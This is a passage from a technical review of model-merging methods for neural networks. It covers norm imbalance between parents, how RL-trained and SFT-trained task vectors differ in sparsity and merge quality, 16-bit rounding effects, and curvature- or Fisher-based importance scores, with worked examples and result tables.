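On eight image tasks, using both versions together raised task arithmetic from 69.1% to 78.9% and TIES-Merging from 72.4% to 78.1%. In a merge of a mathematics model and a chat model based on Llama 2, the weight-based version raised task arithmetic's average from 43.2 to 51.2, which is the 8-point gain that *MAGIC* reports on Llama 2. The lead over the best competing method was 2.3 points. However, the weight-based version lowered the scores of two newer merging methods, Iso-C and Iso-CTS, by about a point because it shrank layers whose outputs needed to grow.

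*MAGIC* multiplies the whole merged layer by one number, so A's share of the result stays the same and the problem of unequal parents remains. For two perpendicular parents, its weight-based formula gives a factor of 1.41 for the plain average whether the parents are equally long or one is 30 times as long as the other. It can set the overall size once the balance between parents is right.

### A procedure for unequal parents

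The first step is to measure the norm of each parent's task vector in each layer. Lee and colleagues computed similar statistics for a model with 7 billion weights in about two minutes on an ordinary processor.

The next step is to divide the longest norm by the shortest in each layer. None of these studies establishes a ratio above which merging fails, but the failures described here involved ratios of about four to seven. If the ratio is below two, tuning λ is probably enough. If the ratio is about the same in every layer, as it was after the learning-rate change in *DisTaC*, one factor per parent should be enough. If it varies a lot, a separate factor for each layer is better.

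The absolute size of the changes matters too, because two equally long vectors can both be too long. This is likely to happen with specialists made by training the base model further on huge amounts of text. Lee and colleagues screened 28 public pairs that didn't include a coding model, and all scored below half of the researchers' danger threshold.

There are several ways to correct an imbalance, and they have different effects. Applied to the example with the short A, they give these TIES merges:

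| Correction | Weight 1 | Weight 3 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.13 | −2.0 | +3.5 |
| Shrink B to A's norm | +0.13 | −0.09 | +0.15 |
| Stretch A to B's norm | +3.1 | −2.0 | +3.5 |
| Give A 40 times B's weight in the election | +0.13 | −2.0 | −0.10 |

**Rescaling** takes almost no computation. Shrinking B reduces its changes to about 4% of their trained size, and B still determines weight 5. Stretching A multiplies its change to weight 1 by more than 20. This is worse, because stretching harms a model much more than shrinking does. Adding the shrunk vector alone to the base model and running that parent's test before merging shows whether the skill has survived. If it hasn't, no merge of that vector will bring it back, and the options are a milder factor or a repair like *DisTaC*'s. The repair took about three seconds on two data-center GPUs for a small image model and would take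 far longer for a large language model. It also needs inputs typical of the parent's task, though 100 unlabeled images per class gave 96% of the full set's accuracy.

**Reweighting** gives the parents different weights in the merge. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) writes TIES-Merging with a weight for each parent, used in the sign election and the average. The average divides by the weights of the parents it includes, so a heavily weighted A can decide weight 5 without its change growing beyond −0.10, but B's unopposed −2.0 on weight 3 still enters in full. In a plain weighted average, giving A 90% of the weight shrinks all of B's changes to a tenth of their size.

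Testing each setting takes most of the compute in reweighting. De Jorge and colleagues reduce this by comparing the merged model's internal signals with each parent's on 128 unlabeled inputs per task, then choosing the merging weights that make the signals most similar. For the laser-scan models, this took about 7 minutes per setting instead of more than 30 GPU-hours. Choudhary and colleagues tested only equal weights, so a different balance might have preserved some of the grading skill.

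**Retraining** the parent with the long vector, using a lower learning rate or fewer steps, takes the most compute of the options and requires the training data. It may work, because adding task vectors that each come from one full-data step is the same as taking one step of joint training on all the tasks. *Model Merging* also reports that merging parents trained for a single epoch can match or beat merging fully trained ones. However, the retrained parent may be worse at its own task. In the Gemma experiment, training the refuser on less data lowered its refusal by 11 points before merging, and the merged model still lost the grading skill.

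## Merging models trained by reinforcement learning

The largest gap in norm mentioned so far, about 30-fold, is between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). SFT trains a model to reproduce example answers. In RL, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. When an automatic checker scores the answers, for instance by running the model's code, researchers call the method RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

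Merging lets developers combine agents trained by RL on different tasks, instead of training one model on all of them. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, consider joint RL training impractical because every task needs its own environment and checker. The developers of UI-TARS-2, a model that operates computer interfaces, trained separate agents by RL and then interpolated between their weights.

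Judging the importance of weight changes by their size is harder in models trained by reinforcement learning (RL), because RL can greatly improve a model while changing its weights very little and leaving many of them unchanged.

### How much of the model RL changes

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten public models before and after RL. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged, against 6 to 15% after SFT. The changes were spread over nearly all the layers. Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models scored as well as those from the first runs or better, so training did not need to change the other weights. More than 90% of the new models' weights also matched those from the first runs, but this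 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most weights keep their starting values in both runs.

RL changes weights so little partly because it trains on the model's own answers, to which the model already assigns high probability. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, measured the norm of the weight change after training Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics in three ways. The norm was 6.50 after SFT on a fixed dataset, 2.36 after SFT on the model's own correct answers, and 0.78 after RL.

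Ren and colleagues also point out that in RL, each answer changes the weights in proportion to how far its score is above or below the model's average. If answers are either right or wrong and the model gets a share p of them right, the average distance is at most √(p(1−p)). This limit is 0.5 when half the answers are right and about 0.1 when 99% are, so training almost stops changing the weights once the model has mastered the task. Ren and colleagues contrast this with SFT, whose updates they treat as equally strong throughout training, although those updates also shrink as the model learns its examples.

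### What counts as an unchanged weight

Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. The models they compared were stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only about two to three significant decimal digits. The gap between neighbouring values that the format can store grows with the value:

| Stored weight | Gap to the next storable value | Does a one-step change pass the 0.00001 threshold? |
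|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00049 | yes |
| 0.01 | 0.000061 | yes |
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | no |

The threshold therefore overlooks small changes to small weights. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead used a test equivalent to checking whether the two stored numbers are identical. It found 36 to 92% of weights unchanged after RL and 0.6 to 19% after SFT. Among the RL models, 53.8% of weights were unchanged in DeepScaleR and 45.5% in DeepCoder. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the threshold on the same two models and got 77.4% and 70.3%. The threshold had wrongly classed about a quarter of each model's weights as unchanged.

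Rounding also hides changes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that training computes a nonzero update for most weights, but 16-bit storage rounds away any update smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.1, that threshold is about 0.0004, and a single RL update is usually smaller. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. This is evidence against Mukherjee and colleagues' view that RL leaves a large part of the network untouched.

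Rounding can't be the full explanation, because training programs commonly keep a 32-bit copy of the weights in which small updates add up. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different groups had trained by RL from the same base model, on different data. In the layer they examined, the overlap between the sets of changed weights (the number changed in both models divided by the number changed in either) averaged 0.55 to 0.60, compared with the 0.37 to 0.47 expected if the changes were randomly placed. Separate RL runs therefore tend to change some of the same weights, so two sparse task vectors will overlap more than expected from their densities alone.

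The rounding matters for merging because it distorts any ranking of changes by size. The smallest possible change to a weight of 0.1 is 64 times the smallest possible change to a weight of 0.001. If most of an RL model's weights moved by only one or two rounding steps, trimming keeps mainly the changes to large weights, regardless of their effect. Zhu and colleagues have evidence against favoring large weights in RL. Training went worst when they let RL update only the weights that make up the main structure of each matrix, while updating only the other, mostly small weights worked almost as well as full training.

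### Merging an SFT model with an RL model

*Decouple before Integration* tests how much the size gap matters by merging two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one trained by SFT and the other by RL on the same mathematics problems. In most layers, the SFT vector has a norm of 15 to 20, while the RL vector's norm is below 1.

The two vectors have opposite signs on 44.91% of the weights, which is less than the 50% expected from two unrelated vectors without zeros, though *Decouple before Integration* treats it as severe interference. If the percentage covers all the weights, RL changed at least that share of them, so its changes were not very sparse. It probably changed about twice that share, since unrelated changes have the same sign half the time.

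The scores are averages over six mathematics tests. In the rows that give weights, the first number multiplies the SFT vector and the second multiplies the RL vector.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 19.0 |
| SFT parent | 44.1 |
| RL parent | 45.5 |
| DARE | 14.5 |
| TIES-Merging | 37.8 |
| TIES-Merging, with the trim described below | 48.4 |
| Plain average (0.5 and 0.5) | 46.3 |
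| Plain sum (1 and 1) | 47.8 |
| Plain sum after trimming | 48.7 |
| Searched weights, no trimming | 49.1 |
| Searched weights with trimming (DoTS) | 49.3 |

*Decouple before Integration* proposes DoTS, which keeps the largest 30% of the entries in each vector and rescales them to restore the vector's norm. It then tries 100 pairs of weights, each between 0 and 2, and picks the pair that makes the merged model answer 64 unlabelled questions most consistently. This takes about 20 GPU-hours. Training one model by SFT and then RL took more than 1,000 GPU-hours, and that model scored 48.2.

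Although the SFT vector's norm was 30 times the RL vector's, adding the two evidently did little to disturb the RL changes. The plain sum beat both parents overall and kept what each did best, whereas it would have behaved like the SFT parent if the SFT vector had dominated. On the AMC competition problems, the RL parent scored 62.0, the SFT parent 52.8, and the sum 60.7. On AIME 2025, a harder competition, the SFT parent scored 22.3, the RL parent 15.3, and the sum 23.9.

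The search also left the norms unequal. With its coefficients of 0.79 for the SFT vector and 1.82 for the RL vector, the SFT contribution is still about 13 times as long as the RL contribution.

Trimming by size neither helped nor hurt much. It added 0.9 points to the plain sum and 0.2 points to the merge with searched weights. Keeping only the largest 10% of the RL vector, with the norm restored, lowered the RL model's score from 44.6 to 43.8. The same trimming lowered the SFT model's score from 44.2 to 43.2. These differences are about as large as the noise, since the RL parent, apparently the same model in both tests, scored 45.5 in the main comparison and 44.6 in the trimming test with nothing removed. So the largest tenth of the RL changes is enough for this model's mathematics, despite the worry about rounding, but the results show no clear sign that discarding the rest improves a merge.

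#### Why TIES-Merging fell below both parents

The disjoint mean better explains the merged model's score of 37.8 than an election that always favoured the SFT vector, which would explain a score near the SFT parent's 44. Suppose SFT moved two weights by +3.0 each, and RL moved one by +0.1 and the other by −0.1. Where the parents' signs agree, the mean is +1.55, about half the SFT change. Where they conflict, the election discards the RL change and the merge keeps the full SFT change of +3.0. The RL changes add almost nothing themselves, but their signs determine which SFT changes the merge cuts roughly in half.

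If nearly all entries survive the trim, TIES-Merging halves the SFT change on about half the weights. The listed settings for the baseline merges include a drop rate of 10%, which would leave 90% of each vector if it also applied to TIES-Merging. If each vector keeps only 30% of its entries and the survivors fall on unrelated weights, a surviving SFT change overlaps with a surviving RL change 30% of the time. The two have the same sign in half of those cases, so only about 15% of the SFT changes are halved. This would explain why trimming raised the score of TIES-Merging by more than ten points, from 37.8 to 48.4, but raised that of a plain sum by less than one. After trimming, electing signs gave no advantage over simply adding the vectors, which scored 48.7.

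DARE's score of 14.5, below the untrained base, is harder to explain. *Decouple before Integration* attributes it to changes in the SFT vector that are too large for DARE. But a layer of this model has roughly 230 million weights, so a norm of 15 to 20 means a typical change of about 0.001, which is below Yu and colleagues' rough limit of 0.002. Dropping 10% of such changes should add less noise than MetaMath-7B tolerated at a drop rate of 90%. A poorly chosen scale or a few very large changes could be responsible, and the result is weak evidence about DARE in general.

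DoTS also beat both parents on a version with 1.5 billion weights, scoring 40.0 against 35.9 and 34.0. But all the parents were mathematics models tested on mathematics, which is a less demanding test than merging agents with different jobs.

### Changes that only one agent made

Yuan and colleagues merged three public agents, all trained with RL from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One writes code, one calls software tools, and one keeps track of information in very long texts. Using the 0.00001 threshold, they found that RL had changed 3.2% of the coding agent's weights, 46.2% of the tool agent's and 54.3% of the memory agent's.

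Yuan and colleagues then sorted each agent's changed weights by whether training had also changed them in another agent. About 41% of the tool agent's changes and 48% of the memory agent's were to weights that had not changed in either of the other two. To find out what these unique changes do, they added only those from one agent to the base model. Scores rose on that agent's task and hardly moved on the others. Shrinking the unique changes to a third of their size removed most of the benefit.

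A plain average of three models does exactly this to every unique change. Yuan and colleagues call the effect signal dilution, and it is the weakness of averaging that TIES-Merging's disjoint mean was meant to remove. Their remedy, Reinforced Agent Merging (RAM), averages a weight over the agents that changed it and leaves out those that did not. With invented changes, in hundred-thousandths, and no trimming in TIES-Merging:

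| Weight | Coding | Tools | Memory | Plain average | TIES-Merging | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +30 | 0 | +10 | +30 | +30 |
| 2 | +24 | +12 | 0 | +12 | +18 | +18 |
| 3 | +20 | −10 | +5 | +5 | +12.5 | +5 |

RAM is thus close to TIES-Merging with a fixed threshold in place of the trim and with no sign election. A variant, RAM+, also enlarges each agent's unique changes to make up for what averaging does to the shared ones. The factor is

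1 + 0.1 × (shared changes / unique changes)

with the ratio capped at 2. From the reported shares, this comes to 1.20 for the coding agent, about 1.15 for the tool agent and 1.11 for the memory agent.

#### Rounding can delete a diluted change

Dilution may remove more than two thirds of a change, because of the 16-bit format. If one agent moved a weight by a single step and the other two left it alone, the average of the three models is a third of a step from the base value. Saving the result in 16 bits rounds it back to the base value, which erases the change. DARE could partly avoid this. With a drop rate of 0.7, it enlarges the changes it keeps 3.3-fold, so after division by three they are still about one step and are not rounded away. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would help to explain why DARE did so much better than task arithmetic in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, even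 though the two methods produce the same merged changes on average.

#### Which skills the merges lost

Each column below averages four tests, and the last column averages all twelve.

| Model | Coding | Tools | Memory | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.3 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 48.70 |
| The specialist for each column | 40.7 | 73.6 | 78.9 | 64.43 |
| Task arithmetic | 42.1 | 61.6 | 71.1 | 58.28 |
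| TIES-Merging | 41.5 | 62.4 | 76.2 | 60.02 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 41.2 | 73.6 | 75.2 | 63.33 |
| RAM | 41.9 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 64.82 |
| RAM+ | 42.8 | 77.1 | 79.7 | 66.55 |

TIES-Merging fell behind mainly on tool use, where it recovered only about 40% of the specialist's gain over the base model. It did as well as RAM on memory. DARE kept all of the tool-use skill, although Yuan and colleagues say it also suffers from dilution.

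The coding column can't show whether the coding agent's skill survived, because the memory agent scores 40.8 on the same four tests. A wider set of sixteen coding scores, which includes picking the best of four attempts, does separate the agents. The coding agent averaged 50.9 on this set, the memory agent 46.1, and the merges between 48.2 and 49.6, with RAM the highest. RAM's gap to the coding agent is expected, because only 6.3% of the coding agent's changes, or about 0.2% of the model's weights, are unique to it. RAM averages the rest with the other agents' changes, as TIES-Merging would where the signs agree.

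RAM+ does outperform the older methods, but probably by less than the table suggests. Two of the tool tests appear, from the scores, to have only 16 and 24 questions, so one more right answer adds about 6 or 4 points. The 0.1 in the RAM+ formula gave the best average on these same twelve tests, while 0.05 and 0.15 gave 65.45 and 65.83, though Yuan and colleagues also tuned the competing methods. When only two agents were merged, the better RAM variant beat the best older method by 1.1 to 3.3 points.

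Merging preserved general abilities in Qwen models, but less well in agents built from a Llama model with 3 billion weights. On a strict instruction-following test, DARE with TIES-Merging scored 9.8 points below the base model, RAM 1.9 below and task arithmetic 1.4 below.

#### Does the disjoint mean also dilute?

Yuan and colleagues write in their main argument that existing methods divide a unique change by the number of models. This is true of versions of TIES-Merging that divide by the number of all parents, but not of TIES-Merging as originally defined. Their appendix gives a narrower reason, which is that TIES-Merging trims every agent to the same density. At 20% density, the coding agent's vector keeps its 3.2% of real changes and another 16.8% that are noise. That noise enters the average wherever it overlaps another agent's real change.

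The coding agent's noise can shrink the tool agent's changes, but the effect should be limited. Noise counts in the mean only when it has the elected sign, which is about half the time. If the noise's location is unrelated to the tool agent's changes, it would halve about 8% of the tool agent's surviving changes. Many of the noise entries may also be exactly zero after 16-bit rounding, and the mean excludes zeros.

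The same fixed density does more harm to the other two agents, a problem also mentioned in the appendix. Keeping 20% of the weights discards 57% of the tool agent's changes and 63% of the memory agent's. Yuan and colleagues tried densities from 10 to 30%, but even 30% would discard about a third of the tool agent's changes. A single density does not suit agents whose changes cover anywhere from 3 to 54% of the weights. A better trim would use a threshold, as RAM does, or a separate density for each agent.

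### Do RL-trained models merge better or worse than SFT models?

Two papers from 2026 report opposite results. Wu and colleagues report that models trained by reinforcement learning (RL) lose far more capability when merged than models trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which they call a sparsity curse. Ren and colleagues report that RL-trained models lose less.

#### The case that they merge worse

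Wu and colleagues merged pairs of public RL models that different groups had trained for mathematics. These are the results on MATH, a set of competition problems, for three RL models and two SFT models. All five started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scores 71.48 without further training.

| Pair | Parents | Plain average | TIES-Merging | SAR-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-RL and Oat-Zero (RL) | 72.54, 80.06 | 63.02 | 55.04 | 70.78 |
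| MATH-RL and GPG (RL) | 72.54, 77.56 | 63.34 | 62.88 | 68.50 |
| Oat-Zero and GPG (RL) | 80.06, 77.56 | 60.84 | 57.34 | 68.56 |
| Aryabhata and Satori (SFT) | 71.52, 45.54 | 71.92 | 71.14 | not tested |

Wu and colleagues' own method, SAR-Merging, starts with the weights that training moved in opposite directions in the two parents. For each one, it keeps the change from the parent whose predictions are more sensitive to that weight. It estimates this sensitivity from gradients on a small set of examples. For all other weights, it adds the parents' changes together. It then randomly drops 20% of the smaller half of the changes that only one parent made, and rescales those that remain. On the first pair, removing the sensitivity rule hurt performance the most, lowering the MATH score from 70.78 to 63.52, about the same as plain averaging.

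Wu and colleagues compare each merged model's score with the average of its two parents' scores. On this measure, plain averaging lost 12 to 18 points for the RL pairs and gained 13 for the SFT pair. But the Satori model had lost 26 points on MATH during fine-tuning, and averaging it with Aryabhata only brought the score back to about the base model's level. On the easier GSM8K problems, the SFT merge did beat both parents, scoring 94.16 against 86.80 for the better one.

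Every merge in the table, including SAR-Merging's, scored below the base model on MATH, although both RL-trained parent models scored above it.

Wu and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. The task vectors of two RL models are almost perpendicular in every layer, which they take to mean that each run learned its own fragile shortcut. They also plotted the internal signals of two parent models and their average, compressed to two dimensions. The average of two SFT models lay on a broad ridge between its parents, while the average of two RL models lay off a narrow ridge. These plots cover only one layer and one pair of models of each kind. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors are also usually almost perpendicular after SFT on different tasks, and those models often merge well.

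Some of the scores may reflect problems with the answer format. Wu and colleagues' coding model solved only 4.76% of GSM8K problems but 57.32% of the much harder MATH problems, so the scoring program probably failed to read its GSM8K answers. If the RL models' developers used different prompts and answer formats, a merged model could lose points for mixing formats even if it could still solve the problems. Two different merges of 1.5-billion-weight models also have identical scores on both tests, 55.64 and 47.34, which looks like a copying error.

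Format is probably not the only reason. When Wu and colleagues merged a mathematics model with the coding model by plain averaging, the merged model solved 15.24% of the HumanEval coding problems, less than half of what either parent solved (32.92% and 36.58%). The parents had conflicting signs on only 1.92% of the weights, so sign conflicts are very unlikely to have caused the loss. The model merged with SAR-Merging solved 30.94%.

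#### The case that they merge better

Ren and colleagues trained models from Llama-3.1-8B for mathematics, code, following instructions, logic puzzles and ranking documents, with one SFT model and one RL model for each task. They merged the models in pairs and measured how much of each parent's score on its own task the merge lost.

| Method | Loss with SFT parents | Loss with RL parents |
|---|---|---|
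| Plain average | 22% | 17% |
| Task arithmetic | 18% | 8.3% |
| TIES-Merging | 19% | 7.1% |
| DARE with TIES-Merging | 19% | 7.1% |

The pattern held for three RL algorithms and for base models of 3, 8 and 24 billion weights. With the largest base model, plain averaging on three tasks lowered performance by 5.6% when the parents were trained by SFT and by 1.7% when they were trained by RL.

Ren and colleagues attribute how well RL models merge to the small size of RL's weight changes. As they moved a parent's weights toward the merged model, its score on its own task fell for SFT parents and stayed level for RL parents. They conclude that RL produces changes that conflict less across tasks. However, the RL changes had only about a tenth of the norm of the SFT changes, so the RL parents moved much less. The test therefore can't distinguish changes that conflict less from changes that are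 merely smaller.

The training set-up also favoured the RL models. Before RL, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on mathematics, code and instructions together so that it could earn rewards. Every RL parent therefore began with three of the five skills, and a merge that lost everything learned in RL would still have them. They describe no such shared start for the SFT runs. The RL advantage was smaller on logic puzzles, which were not part of this preparation. Plain averaging cut the RL puzzle model's score from 85.2 to 37.8, a loss of 56%, against 65% for SFT. With TIES-Merging the gap was wider, at 24% against 58%. Ranking was not part of the preparation either, but neither kind of model lost much there.

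#### What could explain the disagreement

| | Wu and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the RL parents | public models from different groups | one group, one recipe |
| Starting point | a model already specialised in mathematics, or a distilled reasoning model | Llama-3.1-8B after shared SFT on three skills |
| What they merged | mostly two mathematics models | two models for different tasks |
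| Reference score | average of the two parents | the parent trained for that task |
| SFT parents | public, one of them much worse than its base | trained on the same tasks as the RL parents |

Sparsity is a weak explanation for the poor merges, even though Wu and colleagues named their effect after it. They discounted Yuan and colleagues' better results because training had changed many of those agents' weights. But training changed only 3.2% of the weights in Yuan and colleagues' coding agent, and its skill mostly survived merging. Training changed about 53% of the weights in Wu and colleagues' GPG model, nearly as many as in the memory agent, yet its merges were no better than the rest.

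Differences in the training recipe look more important. Parents from one group share prompts, answer formats and special tokens, and their weight changes are about equally large. Public models may have none of this in common. But a merge can still work when different groups trained the parents. Yuan and colleagues' agents were also public, and task arithmetic kept about 90% of the specialists' average score.

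How well two models merge may also depend on their tasks. Two models trained for the same subject both change how the model reasons about the same inputs, perhaps in incompatible ways, while merging in a model trained for code may barely affect how another solves logic puzzles. The DoTS result is evidence against this, since an SFT model and an RL model, both trained for the same mathematics, merged well. However, the RL model's weight changes were tiny compared with the SFT model's, which is not the case when both models are trained by RL.

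Ren and colleagues' comparison is the better controlled of the two, and together with the results on agents it makes it unlikely that RL-trained models merge badly in general. However, the shared SFT stage in their comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of RL. Settling the question would require training SFT and RL models from one common checkpoint, several per task, and merging them both within and across tasks. Rescaling the SFT vectors to the RL norms in some of the merges would show how much of the difference between SFT and RL is due only to the size of the weight changes.

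## Judging importance by something other than size

Wu and colleagues merged RL-trained mathematics models and found that their method, SAR-Merging, kept far more skill than TIES-Merging, mainly because it settled sign conflicts by how sensitive each parent's predictions were to a weight. This sensitivity also matters for weights where the parents don't conflict, and the size of a change doesn't measure it.

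### When size is a fair proxy

Suppose fine-tuning moved weight i by dᵢ, and we undo some of these changes. Expanding the parent's loss around its fine-tuned weights gives

loss increase ≈ −Σ gᵢdᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢdᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ (the last sum over pairs i ≠ j)

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss at weight i, hᵢᵢ is the curvature there, and hᵢⱼ measures how much moving weight j changes the slope at weight i. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Brain Iterative Merging*, spell out the assumptions that reduce this to one score per weight. The slopes vanish if training ended at a minimum, and the pair terms vanish if each weight affects the loss independently. What remains is the familiar squared formula:

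cost of undoing change i = ½ × hᵢᵢ × dᵢ²

Yann LeCun and colleagues used this argument in 1989 to decide which weights to delete from a network.

Undoing a change of 0.001 at a weight with curvature 100 raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.001² = 0.00005. Undoing a change of 0.005 at a weight with curvature 1 raises it by ½ × 1 × 0.005² = 0.0000125. Trimming would discard the smaller change first, even though undoing it raises the loss four times as much.

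The formula squares the size of each change, so size is a fair proxy for importance when curvature varies much less than the squared changes do. A change outranks one five times as large only if its curvature is more than 25 times as high. If curvature within a tensor varied only by a factor of four, ranking by size could misorder only changes within a factor of two of each other.

The variation in curvature is easier to see in one layer's output than in the model's loss. A weight multiplies one input x, so undoing its change d shifts the output by d × x and adds a squared error of d²x². An input ten times as strong as another therefore gives its weights 100 times the curvature. Language models do have signals this uneven. For example, the MetaMath-llema model in the DARE tests had far larger signals at a few positions than elsewhere.

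Scoring changes one at a time by curvature, like ranking them by size, misses small changes that matter only together. Take again the 4,000 changes of 0.1 that all push one unit the same way. If every input is 1, undoing one change adds a squared error of 0.01, and 4,000 such scores sum to 40. Undoing all of them shifts the output by 400 and adds a squared error of 160,000. The difference comes from the pair terms, which the curvature score leaves out.

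### How many of the important changes are large

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CALM*, found important changes by training and then checked how large they were. They merged seven of eight image-classification parents with task arithmetic, then trained a mask that selected, for every weight, either that merged change or the eighth parent's change. They trained it to lower the loss on all eight tasks, with a penalty that kept the number of weights taken from the eighth parent small. They used unlabeled images, with the parents' most confident predictions as labels. The finished mask took about 4% of the weights from the eighth parent.

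The table gives the share of these chosen weights that rank among the eighth parent's largest changes.

| Largest changes | Share expected by chance | Average over eight tasks | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1% | 4% | 2.3–4.9% |
| Top 5% | 5% | 15% | 10.7–17.5% |
| Top 10% | 10% | 25% | 19.9–29.2% |
| Top 20% | 20% | 41% | 35.0–46.6% |
| Top 50% | 50% | 72% | 66.3–76.8% |

The mask was clearly more likely to select large changes. But keeping only the largest 20% of changes, as Yadav and colleagues recommend, would have discarded about 59% of the weights the mask selected, and keeping the largest 50% would still have discarded more than a quarter.

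The overlap probably understates how well size indicates importance. The mask started from a random 0.001% of the weights and was trained for 100 steps, and another selection of weights might have worked equally well.

The mask also reflects the other parents' changes. When Yan and colleagues added only the other seven parents' merged changes to the base model, accuracy on the eighth task averaged 46.9%, slightly below the base model's 48.1%. Resetting the roughly 5% of weights that the mask had chosen raised it to 71.2%, without adding anything from the eighth parent. Many of these weights evidently mattered because of how the other parents had changed them, which can't be determined from the size of the eighth parent's changes.

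### Weights that matter because they barely moved

Fine-tuning may hardly change a weight that the parent model depends on if the base value already suited the task. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call such weights "load-bearing walls" in *PACT*, a model-merging paper unrelated to the medical training method of the same name.

Suppose a weight is 0.5000 in the base model, 0.5002 in parent A and 0.5060 in parent B, and that A's loss has a curvature of 1,000 there. Trimming removes A's change and leaves only B's, so TIES-Merging at λ = 1 sets the weight to 0.5060. Returning the weight to its base value would have raised A's loss by ½ × 1,000 × 0.0002² = 0.00002. Using B's value raises it by ½ × 1,000 × 0.0058² = 0.017, about 840 times as much.

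Scoring A's change by curvature times squared size doesn't help, because the change is close to zero. To see the danger, we have to multiply A's curvature by the squared distance that B would move the weight.

Shi and colleagues looked for such weights in pairs of image models. In each layer, they took the 30% of weights that had changed least in A, and from these the 30% to which A's loss was most sensitive. They then kept only the weights where B's changes were concentrated, which left under 2% of the model.

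Resetting these weights to their base values hardly affected A's accuracy, as expected for such tiny changes. Shi and colleagues then moved the same weights away from their base values by up to 30 times B's changes, and did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen weights. In a separate test, they made a plain merge by adding the two task vectors, then reset only the sensitive weights. All scores are A's accuracy in percent.

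| Task A (task B) | A alone | 30× B's change, sensitive weights | 30× B's change, random weights | Plain merge | Merge, sensitive weights reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car models (scenes) | 86.5 | 5.0 | 70.6 | 78.6 | 79.4 |
| Traffic signs (digits) | 99.9 | 28.0 | 90.5 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| Textures (traffic signs) | 98.4 | 50.7 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 94.7 |

The collapse at 30 times shows that the selected weights are unusually sensitive, but it greatly exaggerates their effect in a merge. Moving a weight 30 times as far multiplies the damage predicted by the quadratic formula by 900. In the actual merges, A lost 6 to 8 points, and resetting the sensitive weights recovered between a tenth and a third of that. That is a large share for under 2% of the weights, but most of the loss came from elsewhere. A fuller test would also measure how much B lost in the reset, and whether resetting the same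 number of B's other changes would have helped A as much.

Finding the sensitive weights this way takes gradients on about 1,000 examples. The merging method that Shi and colleagues built on the idea uses only the weight files. It finds the 15 strongest directions in each of the base model's weight matrices and identifies which of them each parent left unchanged. It then removes the parts of the other parents' task vectors that would change those directions. With eight image tasks, the method raised task arithmetic's score from 70.8% to 75.2% on ViT-B/32, about the same as TIES-Merging (75.1%), and from 84.9% to 92.8% on the larger ViT-L/14, where TIES-Merging scored 86.9%. With 20 tasks on ViT-B/32, it lowered the score slightly, from 60.5% to 59.9%.

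### Estimating sensitivity with Fisher information

A model with 7 billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁹ values of hᵢⱼ, far too many to compute, so merging methods usually keep one number per weight, the diagonal of the Fisher information. They estimate it by computing the gradient of the log-probability of the answer for each example, squaring it for each weight, and averaging over the examples. The result approximates the curvature when the model fits its data well.

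Fisher merging uses these numbers as weights in an average:

merged weight = (F_A × weight in A + F_B × weight in B) / (F_A + F_B)

In the running example, A changed weight 1 by +4.0 and B changed it by +0.5. If A's Fisher value for that weight is nine times B's, the merge moves the weight by +3.65 instead of the plain average's +2.25. The formula also keeps a merged weight close to A's value when A left that weight unchanged but is very sensitive to it.

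In practice, the gain is small. On the eight image tasks with ViT-B/32, Fisher merging scored 2.5 points above plain averaging and about 4 points below TIES-Merging. Mahdavinia, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging*, offer a likely reason. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B for different skills, including mathematics, code and instruction following, and found that the parents had very similar curvature at the same weights. If F_A and F_B are nearly equal everywhere, the formula gives nearly a plain average. Their models were much larger than the image models, so this explanation may not apply to the image results. Their finding also doesn't justify ranking changes by size, which requires similar curvature across different weights of one parent.

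Mahdavinia and colleagues therefore use curvature mainly to select changes. They score each change by its curvature times its squared size, reset the low-scoring ones to the base value, and average the rest with curvature weights. They attribute most of their improvement over other merging methods to the selection step. The changes they kept were concentrated in the token embeddings, where words enter the network, and in parts of the early attention layers.

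#### Reusing what training already computed

Adam, the algorithm that most developers use for fine-tuning, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient to set its step sizes. Mahdavinia and colleagues use these averages as their curvature estimate, so they need no extra passes over the data. But people who publish a model usually upload only its weights, and the averages take up about as much space as the model. Storing only the row and column totals of each matrix of averages takes much less space. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this replaces 16.8 million numbers with 8,192, and the merges were about as good as with the full averages.

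*Fishers for Free?* (2025) tested a similar shortcut on eight fine-tuned versions of T5-large. Merging with the recycled averages worked considerably better than ordinary Fisher merging. The results could be worse when the parents weren't fully trained, probably because the averages covered too few training steps.

#### Using the inputs of each layer

Wang and colleagues avoid gradients by using the layer-output calculation from above. They run a small set of samples through each parent, record the inputs to each layer, and score every weight change by its squared size times the squared input. This needs no labels. But they average the inputs over the samples before squaring them, so an input that is strongly positive on some samples and strongly negative on others would look weak.

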